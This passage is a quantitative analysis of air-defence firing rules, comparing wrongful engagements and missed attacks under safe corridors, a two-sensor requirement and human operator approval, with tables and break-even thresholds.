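- The site holds fire in safe corridors, which 95 per cent of harmless aircraft and 1 of the 10 single attackers use.
- Two sensors must agree. Each has the same error rates as before, but half of the first sensor's false alarms also fool the second.
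- An operator with access to flight plans must approve each shot. The operator rejects 80 per cent of wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of right ones.

A missed attack here means an attacker that the site does not fire at.

| | Wrongful engagements | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rules A | 100 | 2.5 |
| Rules B | 0.6 | 4.3 |

Rules B prevent about 99 wrongful engagements but lead to 1.8 more missed attacks. They are better unless a missed attack is more than about 56 times as bad as a wrongful engagement. If the enemy learns where the corridors are and half of the single attackers use them, missed attacks rise to 7.7 and that threshold falls to about 19 times.

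The overall comparison hides large differences between the safeguards. The next table adds them one at a time, outside the raid.

| Safeguards in use | Wrongful engagements | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 0.5 |
| Corridors | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Corridors and second sensor | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Corridors, second sensor and operator | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The corridors prevent 100 wrongful engagements for each extra missed attack, but the second sensor prevents only about six and the operator about five. If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a wrongful engagement, then on these figures alone the site should keep the corridors and drop the other two safeguards. The law may still require those two when the crew has time for further checks. The figures also depend on the order in which the safeguards are added. Without the corridors, the second sensor would prevent about 105 wrongful engagements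 for each extra missed attack.

Changing modes matters most during the raid. If the site kept the two-sensor rule and human approval, and the operator answered only 60 per cent of the recommendations in time, it would miss about 19 of the 40 attackers instead of 2 and prevent at most 0.1 wrongful engagements. But if the crew left the raid rules in force for a day after normal traffic resumed, with no corridors, they should expect about three wrongful engagements.

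Outside the raid, Rules B should lead to about one wrongful engagement for every 20,000 harmless aircraft. The site could check that figure by running the whole system, including its operators, with the weapons disconnected. At 10,000 aircraft a month, the check would require six months without a mistaken decision to fire.
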